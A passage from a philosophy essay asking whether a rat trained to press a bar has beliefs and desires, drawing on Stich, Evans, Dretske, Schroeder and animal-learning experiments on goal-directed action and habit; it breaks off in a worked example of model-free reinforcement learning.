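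Eckhard Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl. He had retouched one to make her pupils larger. The men regularly found the girl in that photograph more attractive, so they had somehow registered the size of her pupils, though they generally couldn't identify any difference between the two photographs.

Stich argues that beliefs have two features that these states lack. One is that we have access to our beliefs. If you ask a normal, cooperative adult about something she believes, she can generally tell you, and she becomes aware of the belief as she does so. Some mechanism is supposed to block this access to the unconscious beliefs that Freudians describe, but nothing seems to be blocking our access to the rules of grammar.

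Access doesn't help much in deciding whether rats have beliefs, because rats cannot report anything. It doesn't even settle the photograph case, since some of the men might have noticed the pupils if asked about them. Stich admits that the intuition that the state is not a belief is weakest here, and he thinks what remains of it rests on the other feature, inferential integration.

Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief, given suitable further beliefs, can help someone infer almost any other. People need not draw every inference that logic allows, and the inferences they draw need not all be valid. A subdoxastic state can lead to only a few beliefs. The state that registers a shifted dot, for example, may lead to a belief about which dots look nearer, and perhaps to a few other beliefs about what the viewer sees, but to nothing else.

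Stich illustrates the difference by comparing subdoxastic states with beliefs that have the same content. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule is part of your grammar, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believe that the rule is part of your grammar, you will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if the rule is merely stored in the mechanism that processes your language, you won't draw any conclusion about Chomsky. (Stich doubted that speakers store rules this way, but assumed it to keep the example simple.) Similarly, a man who believes that the girl's pupils and earlobes are both larger in one photograph may infer that several of her features are larger. He probably won't infer this if he believes only that her earlobes are larger and has registered the difference in her pupils without forming a belief about it.

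The isolation also holds in the other direction. If a trustworthy person told you, or an instrument showed you, that a dot on your left retina was slightly displaced, you could come to believe it. But probably no belief of yours could put your visual system into the state that registers the displacement.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman, by contrast, argued that perception involves inference all the way down to the stimulation of the retina, and that people believe whatever they use as data for inference, so retinal stimulations are themselves beliefs. Stich agrees that there may well be inference at this level but denies that only beliefs can take part in it. He also points out that Harman has trouble saying what these beliefs are. A typical person knows nothing about her retina, so it seems wrong to say she has beliefs about how light is stimulating it. Harman suggested that the content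 of the stimulations might be impossible to put into words. Stich thinks the content is easy to state, and that the difficulty disappears once we stop insisting that every state with content is a belief.

Stich argues that the dispute is about more than how to use the word "belief". If we used the word Harman's way, he says, the boundary between integrated states and other states would still exist, and psychologists would have to invent a new word for the integrated states.

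On Stich's test, the rat's C looks much more like one of Hess's subdoxastic states than like a belief. It has one established route in, from the light, and one route out, to the bar. Suppose the experimenter is in the room whenever the light is on, and the rat also has a state that indicates the experimenter's presence. The training gives C no tendency to make the rat expect the experimenter, or to change if the experimenter doesn't appear.

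However, the states that register binocular disparity are isolated from a large body of beliefs that the same person has, whereas a rat may have no such body of beliefs for C to be cut off from. One could fairly say that the rat has a very small mind, in which C is as well integrated as anything else, if C interacted with the rat's few other states. But if each state only triggers its own response, the states do not form even a small network, any more than three switches that each work their own lamp do.

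### Thoughts with parts

Stich's examples suggest that inferential integration is different from combinatorial structure, though the two are easy to confuse. The state that registers a displaced dot may well have parts. One could stand for the dot's position and another for the size of the displacement, so that any position could be combined with any size. The state would then have combinatorial structure but still be isolated from the viewer's beliefs. Conversely, a creature might have a few states that have no parts but still interact, so that being in two of them at once puts it into a third.

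The British philosopher Gareth Evans gave the best-known statement of the requirement that thoughts have structure in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), where he called it the generality constraint. If someone can think that *a* is F, she must also have the conceptual resources to think that *a* is G, for every property G of which she has a conception. She must also be able to think that *b* is F, for every object *b* she can think about. Evans made an exception for predicates of the wrong category for the object, such as "is asleep" applied to the number seven.

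The constraint concerns what a thinker is able to think. Someone who can think that her neighbour is tall and that her dentist is rich may never have wondered whether her dentist is tall. She still satisfies the constraint if only a lack of interest has stopped her. On Evans's view, thinking that the dentist is tall combines the ability to think about the dentist with the ability to think of something as tall, and each ability is also used in other thoughts. He did not claim that thoughts are made of sentences in the head.

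Someone who can think about *m* objects and *n* properties can combine these *m* + *n* abilities to have *m* × *n* simple thoughts. With fifty of each, one hundred abilities provide 2,500 thoughts, and learning one new property immediately makes fifty more possible. A creature whose states have no parts would need a separate state for each of the 2,500 conditions, and learning to recognise one would not help it represent the others.

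Suppose C represents that the light is on. Under the generality constraint, this counts as a thought only if the rat can also represent other things about the light, such as that it is dim or hot, and can represent that something else is on. Perhaps a rat can represent some of these things, but C's having been recruited doesn't show that it can, since Dretske's account works just as well if C is a single nerve cell that fires when the light is on. Such a cell has no part that stands for the light and no part that stands for its being on. By Evans's standard, it would not amount to a thought about the light, even if its function is to indicate that the light is on.

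In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave a different argument for combinatorial structure. They started from what they took to be a fact about minds, that the ability to think certain thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. They called this systematicity. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. In general, anyone who can represent that *a* stands in the relation R to *b* (*a*R*b*) can also represent *b*R*a*.

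Fodor and Pylyshyn held that people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and that the best explanation is that mental representations have constituents. If the first thought contains one part for John, one for loving and one for the girl, then anyone who has it already has everything needed for the second. They added that mental processes must respond to how the parts are arranged, because otherwise the two thoughts would have the same effects. They argued similarly that people who can infer P from "P and Q" can also infer P from "P and Q and R", as one would expect if the mind responds to the form these thoughts share.

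Fodor and Pylyshyn were criticizing neural networks in which each unit stands for a whole condition and the connections only pass activity between units. Such a network can have a unit for *a*R*b* and none for *b*R*a*. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could also have structured representations, but they argued that being a network does not guarantee systematicity, so it does not explain why minds are systematic.

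Evans's requirement on C differs from that of Fodor and Pylyshyn, the two critics of networks. Evans's constraint is a condition for having a thought at all, so a state that fails it is not a thought. Systematicity is a generalisation about the minds we know, so a mind that lacked it would be a surprising exception. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it unlikely that only creatures with language are systematic, because there would then have to be animals that could represent *a*R*b* but not *b*R*a*.

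If they are right about animals, rats have structured representations. This would not vindicate Dretske's account, because recruitment does not explain the structure. Suppose training recruits a state that indicates that the light is above the bar. The rat's success in the box gives us no reason to expect that it also has a state for the bar being above the light, which never happens there. If it does have one, that is because of how its visual system already represented positions before training.

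Dretske could accept all of this, because learning recruits whatever indicators a creature already has, and some of these may have parts. A desert ant that wanders away from its nest keeps track of the direction and distance home. If it distinguished twelve directions and ten distances, it could represent 120 nest locations with only twenty-two settings, without learning each location separately. If training gave such a state control over some new movement, the recruited state would have combinatorial structure. The indicators in the standard examples of recruitment, however, do not need parts.

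### Maps and partial generality

The parts of the ant's representation combine in only one way, to represent how to get home. A defender of animal belief can reply that philosophers have taken too demanding a picture of thought from human language. Dretske adopted Ramsey's description of beliefs as maps by which we steer, and maps have no subjects or predicates.

Elisabeth Camp develops this idea in *Thinking with Maps* (2007). The symbols on a map can be rearranged, so a mapping system that can show the church north of the river can also show the river north of the church. Maps therefore have the kind of systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, though they lack the structure of sentences. Unlike a sentence, an ordinary map cannot easily show that there is a well somewhere in the county without putting it in a particular place, or that the bridge is either here or a mile upstream.

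Maps are well integrated in some respects. A map with ten landmarks fixes 45 distances between pairs of them, and moving one landmark will usually change nine of these at once, without anyone having to infer the changes one by one. A map can also guide many different actions. An animal with a map of its surroundings can use it to find water when thirsty and to get back to its burrow when frightened, and it may take routes it has never used before. This looks like a modest version of the plasticity that Ludwig found in beliefs. If some animals navigate this way, it would be unreasonable to deny that they have beliefs just because their representations are not like sentences.

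This reply works better for animals that navigate than for the rat in Dretske's example. The light's being on is not a location, and C's relations to other symbols do not change when C occurs. If we call C a map, as Dretske's use of Ramsey suggests, we consider only how it steers behavior and ignore the features that make maps a plausible alternative to sentences.

One can also accept that thoughts need structure but deny that they need as much as Evans required. Peter Carruthers, in *Invertebrate Concepts Confront the Generality Constraint* (2009), argued that a creature can have a concept if it can combine that concept with some of its others, even if not with all of them. A bee that can combine each of several landmarks with each of several directions would meet this weaker condition.

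The weaker condition seems more reasonable. Evans's full constraint describes an ideal thinker well, but it would be strange if a creature had no thoughts just because it could combine its concepts in only 2,400 of 2,500 possible ways. Once we allow exceptions, though, it is hard to say how many are too many. Generality seems to come in degrees, and inferential integration may too, since Stich says only that *almost* any belief can lead to almost any other.

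Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, defends a view of this kind about reasons for action. She thinks animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they have reasons they cannot use elsewhere. An animal's reasons might be limited to social contexts, for example, or to contexts that involve symbols. She accepts that an animal's reasons are its own only if they form part of a larger whole and the animal can make mistakes, but argues that it can meet both requirements without being inferentially promiscuous.

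An experiment with chimpanzees by Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson shows what such a limit could look like. A chimpanzee pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, and the experimenters gave that dish to another chimpanzee and the remaining dish to the one that had pointed. To get more sweets, it should have pointed to the smaller amount, but the chimpanzees kept pointing to the larger. They did much better when the experimenters replaced the sweets with numerals the animals had already learned, and they went back to their old mistake when the sweets returned. They seem to have been able to use the rule with numerals but not with visible food. It seems more natural to conclude that the sight of the sweets kept them from acting on the rule than that they never understood it. A person on a diet may likewise know which plate to choose and still take the other.

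Hurley's view makes it easier for a rat to have reasons, because those reasons could be limited to the training box. But even there, C would have to be part of a larger whole. At a minimum, C would have to combine with what the rat wants, so that the rat presses the bar while it wants the food and stops when it doesn't, without further training at the bar.

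## Desire as receptivity to reward

If the rat presses because it wants food, some state of the rat has to count as wanting it, and Dretske proposes one in the fifth chapter of *Explaining Behavior*. As Ludwig summarises the proposal, an animal has a pure desire for an outcome R if it tends to build a link between an indicator and a movement when that movement brings about R. The desire is for R because R strengthens the link. A hungry rat has a pure desire for food in this sense, but a rat that has eaten its fill will learn little or nothing from a pellet.

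Fred's desire to go to the kitchen is different, because arriving in kitchens does not reward him. Dretske treats such desires as derived from pure desires with the help of beliefs, in this case Fred's desire for a drink and his belief that there is one in the kitchen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a similar process for instrumental desires, or desires for something as a means to something else. A person who wants q and concludes that p would make q more likely comes to want p as well. If she is rational, she wants p more strongly the more she wants q and the more useful p appears to be.

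A rat can also come to want new things without such reasoning. If a click regularly comes just before the food, the click may itself begin to strengthen the rat's behaviour. By Dretske's definition, the rat then has a pure desire for the click. A person who wanted to hear the click only because she believed it meant food would have a derived desire, and she would lose it as soon as she learned the dispenser was empty. The rat's receptivity to the click would fade only after the click had repeatedly come without food.

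### What the rat's desire explains

Suppose that in a box, while a light is on, pressing a bar delivers food and pulling a chain delivers water. An experimenter trains a hungry rat and a thirsty rat there. The hungry rat learns to press the bar, and the thirsty rat learns to pull the chain. In both rats, an internal state C, which indicates that the light is on, comes to control the movement. What C indicates explains why each rat acts when the light is on and not in the dark. It cannot explain why one presses and the other pulls, because C indicates the same thing in both. They learned different movements because, during training, the hungry rat was receptive to food and the thirsty rat was receptive to water.

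The desire is therefore part of the structuring cause, and in this respect Dretske's account of desire may be easier to defend than his account of belief. Ludwig objected that C acquires its function too late to explain why C causes the movement. But the rat was receptive to food before it earned any pellets, so its receptivity came early enough to help create that causal link. Ludwig says that criticisms like his also apply to Dretske's account of desire, but this one does not seem to.

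The explanation might seem empty. If a desire for food is just a tendency for food to strengthen behaviour, we seem to be saying that food strengthened the rat's pressing because food tends to strengthen behaviour. The philosopher Carolyn Morillo argued on similar grounds that desires must be distinct from actions, since otherwise they could explain actions only trivially. Dretske can reply that the rat's receptivity has a physiological basis, which we can identify in other ways, such as by how long the rat has gone without eating.

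It is less clear exactly what the rat wants. A successful press brings a pellet, then its taste, then nourishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same issue about a woman, Nora, who wants tea, asking whether having a cup would satisfy her or whether she has to drink it, and whether it has to be soon. There seems to be a fact of the matter about what would satisfy her, and about what would satisfy an owl that wants a vole. An experimenter could make some progress with the rat by testing whether pellets that taste the same but contain no nourishment still strengthen pressing. C's content was harder to settle because it depended on a history in which the light and the availability of food always occurred together.

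### Acting now and by new means

We usually cite a desire to explain what somebody is doing now, whereas receptivity to reward explains why learning built a link in the past. This suggests an objection:

1. A desire helps to explain why an agent acts on a particular occasion, even if the agent uses a means that has never brought the reward before.
2. A receptivity to R explains only why R strengthened certain links in the past.
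3. So a receptivity to R is not a desire for R.

The second premise is too strong. The rat is hungry during later sessions too, and its hunger may help cause each press, which would explain why a well-fed rat ignores the light. Dretske can say that a single condition of the rat both makes food rewarding and helps drive the pressing. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, list him among philosophers who think desires are essentially motivating states, so they presumably read him this way. But the same condition need not have both effects. Food might strengthen behaviour in an animal that isn't driven to look for it, and in some experiments a rat's motivation changes before its trained actions do.

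New ways of getting a reward are harder to explain. Suppose a thirsty traveller finds a water dispenser of a kind she has never seen, reads the instructions, and gets a drink. Water has never strengthened these movements in her. The natural explanation is that she wants water, believes the dispenser will provide it, and so has a derived desire to operate it. Dretske can give this explanation only if her beliefs and desires can combine to produce behaviour she has never learned, and recruitment does not explain how they could. A rat that is receptive to food but cannot believe that an untried movement will bring food has no derived desire to make that movement.

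### Wanting what one has never had

A definition of desire as receptivity to reward can account for the many things people want that have never rewarded them, though these might seem to be counterexamples. A person can be receptive to a reward before ever receiving it, just as a glass can be fragile before anyone drops it. For example, a child who has never tasted mango may already be disposed to find it rewarding, so that tasting it would make her more likely to repeat whatever she did to get it.

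The definition now seems to give people too many desires. In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) imagines a woman, Marge, who has never tasted frog legs and finds the thought of eating them disgusting. She tries them at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, loves them, and orders them on later occasions. Since frog legs would have rewarded her all along, the definition seems to imply that she desired them even when they disgusted her. The definition also seems to miss some desires. In another example, Homer remembers loving a certain chocolate bar as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it much too sweet. If the bar doesn't reward him, the definition seems to imply that he didn't desire it.

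Pober aims these cases at a later reward theory by the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, but they are equally strong objections to Dretske's. A defender can reply that Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Homer wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would provide it. Pober accepts that this is possible but thinks it leaves out the desires we would naturally attribute to Marge and Homer.

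Dretske's distinction helps more than Pober's discussion suggests, because Homer can have a derived desire for the bar, based on his false belief about it. Marge had no such belief about frog legs, so she had no derived desire for them. The reply works less well for a flavour unlike anything Marge has tasted. If that flavour would reward her, Dretske has to say that she already has a pure desire for it, although she cannot imagine it. It seems more accurate to say that she would like it if she tried it.

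People also want things that no action could bring about. In examples the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Schroeder, someone might want pi to be a rational number, want never to have been born, or want a committee to decide in her favour whatever she does. Schroeder uses these examples against the view that a desire is a disposition to act. Dretske's account can handle the committee example, since good news could strengthen whatever she was doing when it came. But it has trouble with the desire never to have been born, because that outcome could not follow anything she did.

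One could say that people only wish for such things and do not really desire them, or that some of these desires derive from others. For example, a man in great pain may want never to have been born because he wants there to have been no such pain. But suppose a woman wants, for its own sake, that her great-grandchildren flourish long after her death. Their flourishing will come too late to strengthen anything she does. At most, *thinking* that they will flourish could strengthen her behavior now, which suggests that a theory of this kind should be about representations of what we want, not the outcomes themselves.

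### Learning without wanting

Suppose a man bites his nails more often when a certain tune follows the biting, though he has never noticed this. The tune gives him no pleasure, he doesn't miss it when it stops, and he wouldn't cross the room to switch it on. He is receptive to the tune in Dretske's sense, but it is very hard to believe that he wants to hear it.

One objection to treating desire as receptivity to reward is that a creature could be receptive to an outcome without being disposed to pursue it or to have feelings about it, whereas anyone who desires something must have at least one of these dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a creature that supposedly desires sunny days. Sunshine doesn't please it, clouds don't bother it, and it would do nothing to bring about a sunny day even if it could. Under the theory, its state is a desire only because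 of the role that representations of sunny days play in its learning. The encyclopedia cites Michael Bratman's *Dretske's Desires* (1990) among the works that make versions of this criticism.

A defender could answer that nothing like this happens in the animals we know, which tend to be attracted to what rewards them. This is a fair point about rats, but it doesn't make the definition correct. If the attraction is what makes us willing to say that the hungry rat wants food, then receptivity to reward is at best a sign of the desire.

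### What speaks for the act

A desire should also help to rationalise the action. In one of Ludwig's examples, someone opens a window because she wants fresh air and thinks that opening it will help. This explanation shows what she saw in opening it. Ludwig doubts that Dretske's account provides for this, citing *Desires as Reasons* (1990), Dennis Stampe's discussion of Dretske's book. The argument needs the premises that a reason must present the action as worthwhile in some respect and that a receptivity to R does not do this. The fact that fresh air has strengthened somebody's window-opening in the past explains the movement, but not what she saw in it.

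Stampe held that to desire something is for it to seem good to you. He compared this seeming to perception and distinguished it from a belief that the thing is good. You can consistently say that something is good although it doesn't seem good to you, but Stampe thought that you cannot consistently say that you want something that doesn't seem good to you. If he is right, receptivity to reward is not enough for desire. However, rats seem to want to get away from cats, and they probably do not represent anything as good.

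There is a less demanding way to meet the requirement. In *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss argue that feelings of attraction and aversion give us reasons to act because of what it is like to have them. On their view, a desire provides a reason only insofar as it is a disposition to have such feelings. A rat may well feel drawn to food without any concept of the good. But then the attraction would provide the reason, and Dretske's definition does not mention attraction.

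Rivals of Dretske who treat desire as a disposition to act face a similar problem. Warren Quinn described a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for wanting the radios on. Quinn thought that this man does not desire to turn on radios, so a bare disposition to act does not show what counts in favor of the act either.

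### Schroeder's theory

Schroeder developed Dretske's proposal into a complete theory of desire in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and later defended it with Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On this theory, a creature desires p when its representations of p help to drive its learning from reward. The woman who cares about her great-grandchildren poses no problem for this theory, because she can represent their flourishing now. Someone can also represent never having been born, even though that could never reward her.

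Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, contrasts this approach with two more familiar ones. On action-based theories, to desire p is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring about p. The mention of belief excludes tics, since a woman who tends to stutter does not thereby desire to stutter. Stampe objected that a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault may, out of nerves, be disposed to serve that way without wanting to double-fault. On pleasure-based theories, to desire p is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that p, and displeasure in its seeming that not-p. Some philosophers combine the two. Sinhababu (2005), in *What desire is*, requires a desire both to motivate action and to be connected with pleasure or displeasure.

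Whether the rat can be said to desire food depends heavily on the theory of desire. If desires are dispositions to do what one *believes* will bring about an outcome, the rat can desire food only if it can have beliefs about how to get it, and it is unclear whether its proto-belief counts as one. Reward-based and pleasure-based theories allow us to attribute a desire to the rat without first settling whether it has beliefs.

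Schroeder's theory has an advantage in explaining the strength of desires. A father's concern for his daughter may move him less when he is sleepy or in a low mood, but he presumably doesn't care about her any less then. If the desire consists in how representations of her welfare drive learning, its strength can stay the same while its effects on action and feeling vary. A theory that identifies the desire with those effects has more trouble accounting for this.

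### The dopamine argument

Schroeder bases his case on neuroscience. Certain cells in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, and these cells are central to what neuroscientists call the reward system. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Desires are whatever actually causes the actions, feelings and patterns of attention that we associate with desire.
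2. In human beings, the reward system is the single common cause of these effects.
3. What the reward system produces is a learning signal. Pleasure and movement are among its further effects.
4. So desires are the states through which representations contribute to this learning signal.

Pober explains how the signal works. The system continually compares the reward the animal is receiving with the reward it expected. If r is the reward received and v is the reward expected, the error is

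δ = r − v

A positive error strengthens the behaviour that led to the reward, and a negative one weakens it. Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back as his partner approaches. His partner smiles and the dance continues smoothly. If Juan's brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, the smile is a reward for him, perhaps because he wants his partner's approval.

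In an experiment that Wolfram Schultz and colleagues reported in 1992, monkeys received apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. At first they pressed both levers somewhat erratically, and their dopamine cells became more active when the juice arrived. Later they pressed only the left lever, and the cells responded to the light instead. Suppose the juice is worth 1. On an early trial the monkey expects nothing, so the juice produces a prediction error of 1 − 0 = 1. Once the monkey has learned what the light means, the light raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, which counts as an error of 1. The juice is then fully expected, so it produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0.

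A trained monkey still wants juice when the juice no longer produces a signal. Schroeder's theory allows for this, because the juice still enters the calculation as a reward, and if the juice had not come, the prediction error would have been −1. For him, a desire is a standing arrangement in the brain, which can exist while someone is asleep. Pober compares it to a light bulb, which is there even when it is off. A representation of the thing desired can switch it on.

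Morillo agreed with Schroeder that the reward system is the common cause, but she identified dopamine release with pleasure itself and so concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure. The reward system is active when people feel pleasure, and stimulating it with drugs or electrodes causes pleasure, but we would expect the same if the system merely caused pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the reward system, and rats that have lost their reward systems can still enjoy tastes. These findings count heavily against Morillo's identification, but Schroeder still needs his first premise to show that the learning signal, rather than pleasure or motivation, is what makes something a desire.

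### Is desire a natural kind?

The first premise treats desire as a natural kind, whose nature scientists have to discover. Water is the usual example. People first picked it out as the clear liquid that falls as rain and fills lakes, and chemists later discovered that it is H₂O. A sample of H₂O is still water even if it is frozen, dirty or undrinkable. Similarly, Schroeder can say that we pick out desires by their usual effects on action and feeling, although these effects are not what makes them desires. He can therefore accept that the creature which neither enjoys sunny days nor does anything about them might still desire them. He could add that we find this strange only because the desires we know have other effects.

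This reply shows that the example does not by itself refute Schroeder's theory, but the reply depends on our using the word "desire" the way we use "water". Noa Latham and Andrew Brook responded to the theory in a 2006 symposium on Schroeder's book in the journal *Dialogue*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Latham's paper and Brook's "Desire, Reward, Feeling" (2006), along with Bratman's paper, for versions of the objection that a desire cannot lack all its familiar effects. Nobody learns what a desire is by hearing about reward-based learning, and our ordinary ideas about desire are nearly all about what people do and feel. A supporter of Schroeder has to hold either that these ideas place no limits on what desires could turn out to be or that they include the idea of a hidden nature.

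The title of Latham's paper, *Three Compatible Theories of Desire*, suggests that the three theories need not be rivals, which might be true if they answered different questions. For example, the meaning of "desire" might depend on action and pleasure, while the reward system underlies desires in human beings. But then the discovery about the brain would give us no reason to attribute desires to a creature that had only reward learning.

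The word "reward" also calls for caution because, as the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Three Faces of Desire* points out, Schroeder mainly uses it in the experimental psychologist's sense, for a cause of reinforcement. In everyday speech, a reward is something a person is glad to get. It sounds almost obvious that we want rewards in the everyday sense, but the tune that makes a man bite his nails is a reward only in the technical sense.

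The argument also leaves it unclear which creatures or systems belong to the kind. Pober describes the reward system functionally, by its inputs, outputs and the calculations in between, and says that in mammals the midbrain dopamine circuit performs this function. If desires are states of that circuit, rats have them but creatures without such a circuit do not. The theory applies much more widely if any system that performs the same function can have desires. Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, welcomes the theory's making desires in machines less counterintuitive.

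The rat is a good candidate for having desires on either version. It has a reward system much like ours, and it apparently feels and acts in ways that go with wanting food. But this supports the claim that rats have desires more than it supports defining desire as receptivity to reward, because the rat has both the receptivity and the familiar effects of desire.

### Received and expected reward

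Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks that Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong ones. They identify desires with the states that determine how much reward the animal has received. But someone who wants something typically tries to get it, and does so before any reward arrives. The expected reward, by contrast, rises as soon as the monkey sees the light. Pober therefore proposes that to desire p is to expect, through the reward system, that p will be rewarding. Such an expectation differs from a belief. Marge believed that she would dislike frog legs, while Homer's watering mouth was a sign of his reward system's expectation about the chocolate bar.

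This dispute involves the earlier distinction between explaining how a link was built and explaining what an animal does now. Received reward is well suited to the first task, and expected reward to the second. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that the monkey expects juice to be rewarding only because of how its brain responded to juice in the past, so the states they identify with desire still contribute indirectly to what it does. This is a reasonable description of the causes, but many things help to produce a desire without being one. Pober's proposal seems closer to what we mean when we say that the monkey wants juice.

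Pober also notes that some neuroscientists, including Kent Berridge, doubt that the brain areas Schroeder picked out compute reward the way he described. Pober thinks the idea that the brain predicts reward and learns from its errors is still safe, but the doubt makes it risky to rest any theory of desire on one account of what dopamine does.

Arpaly and Schroeder had a more philosophical reason for rejecting expected reward, which is that predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Philosophers often say that beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit, meaning that a belief should change if it does not match the world, but the world should change if it does not match a desire.

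### Affective desires and goals

Carruthers (2025), in *Pleasure and Desire*, denies that desires, as opposed to intentions, have this direction of fit. He holds that a desire is a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it. When someone deciding what to do imagines an option, her brain's valuation systems respond to the imagined outcome with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, and this feeling becomes part of how she represents the outcome. Carruthers thinks that pleasure carries information about what is good for the organism in evolutionary terms, so a desire can be correct or incorrect, much as a belief can. When Homer's mouth waters at a very sweet chocolate bar, then, his desire might misrepresent the bar's value.

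Desires in this sense, which Carruthers calls affective, are distinct from goal states, and he thinks many philosophers confuse the two. An affective desire contributes to a calculation of how good each option is likely to be. The resulting decision produces an intention, which the world is supposed to conform to. Carruthers adds that a desire includes an urge to move, which leads to action unless something inhibits it. The urge affects decisions only indirectly, through the effort and unpleasantness of resisting it.

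If he is right, Schroeder's natural-kind argument has a further problem. The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued that the word "emotion" covers at least two different kinds of state, much as "jade" covers two minerals, and that scientists should stop treating it as the name of a single kind. The word "desire" may also cover more than one kind of state. A person who keeps a promise to help a friend move house may have the goal of helping while taking very little pleasure in the prospect, and a person on a diet may feel strongly drawn to a cake without having the goal of eating it. The reward system might explain the attraction to the cake much better than the goal of helping the friend.

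Carruthers's account has clear advantages over Dretske's. It explains how someone can want something she has never had, since she can imagine it with pleasure, and that pleasure gives her a reason to act. It also requires more of the animal. To have such a desire for food when the light comes on, the rat must represent the food, or getting it, as pleasant. To press because of that desire, it must also represent pressing as a way of getting the food. Learning could instead have left it with a state that makes it press whenever the light is on, without its representing food at all.

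## Experiments that separate goal-directed action from habit

The movements a rat makes when it presses a bar for food do not show whether it represents the food. Psychologists can investigate this by changing the food's value or the effect of pressing, and watching how the rat responds. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend a criterion they first proposed in 1990. They hold that mental states with content explain an animal's action only if experiments show that the action depends on a belief that the action causes some outcome and on a desire for that outcome. They write the belief as *cause (R, access (O))*, where R is the response and O the outcome. For the rat, this is the belief that pressing the bar gives it access to food.

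An experimenter can test why the rat presses by changing either the causal relation between pressing and food or the value of the food to the rat. If the rat presses because it believes that pressing brings food, it should stop once it has had the chance to learn that pressing no longer brings food, or even prevents it. If it presses because it wants the food, it should stop when it no longer wants the food, even if pressing would still work.

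Dickinson later defined a goal-directed action as one that comes from two interacting representations that together rationalise the action, one of the causal relation between action and outcome and one of the outcome's current value. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* matches the first with a belief and the second with a desire. A habit is a link between a stimulus and a response, and its strength depends only on past rewards, not on what the animal wants now or what the action will now bring about. A trained indicator-response mapping is a habit in this sense.

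### Outcome devaluation

Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then injected the rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so that some came to dislike the food they had worked for and others came to dislike the free food. When the rats were given the lever again, pressing it delivered no food. The rats that disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

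Both groups had been ill and had eaten both foods, so a general effect of illness cannot explain the difference. The rats also had not learned at the lever that pressing now brought something nasty, because no food came during the test. A simple link between the lever and pressing would have been equally strong in both groups. The rats seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now disgusting.

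Another possible explanation is that the lever became less attractive when the food did. A lever that regularly comes with food also signals food, and animals tend to approach such signals. To exclude this explanation, Dickinson and colleagues in 1996 had rats push a single pole to the left for one food and to the right for another, so that both actions involved the same object. The rats pushed less in the direction that had earned the devalued food.

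The drop in pressing also has to be selective, because a general loss of interest in pressing would not show that the rat connects each lever with its own outcome. In another experiment, rats pressed one lever for food pellets and a second for a sucrose solution, and the experimenters let them eat or drink their fill of one before the test. Normal rats then pressed less on the lever that had delivered that reward. Rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in motivation, pressed less on both levers.

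With longer training, the effect of devaluation can disappear. Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that devaluation reduced lever pressing in rats that had earned 100 rewards but not in rats that had earned 500. The extra rewards had apparently turned the action into a habit.

This is awkward for Dretske, because if recruitment produces beliefs, the rat with 500 rewards should be at least as clear a case of belief as the rat with 100. But by Heyes and Dickinson's criterion, only the less-trained rat's pressing has a belief-desire explanation.

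Dretske could say that the rat with 500 rewards still has its belief but no longer acts on it. Similarly, a man who has moved house may turn towards his old address on the way home from work, although he knows where he lives. But the state that controls the turn is not his belief about where he lives, and on Dretske's account an indicator becomes a belief by gaining control over behaviour.

The reward schedule matters as well as the amount of training. On a ratio schedule, each press has a certain chance of earning food, so a rat that presses twice as fast earns about twice as much. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, and pressing faster earns hardly any more. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found in 1983 that devaluation reduced pressing more after ratio training than after interval training. This makes sense if a rat on an interval schedule has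 little evidence that its pressing affects how much food it gets.

### Model-free and model-based learning

Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of reinforcement learning that differ in a similar way. A model-free learner stores a value for each action, based on the rewards that have followed it, but keeps no record of what those rewards were. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and uses this to calculate the action's value when choosing. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) treats model-based learning as the source of goal-directed behaviour and compares model-free learning to habit.

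Suppose a box contains a lever that delivers a pellet worth 1 and a chain that delivers sucrose worth 0.8. After each trial, the model-free learner shifts the value Q of the action it has just taken by a fraction α, the learning rate, of the prediction error:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

If α is 0.5 and both values start at zero, four trials with each action give the following values.

| Trials with each action | Lever | Chain |
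|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

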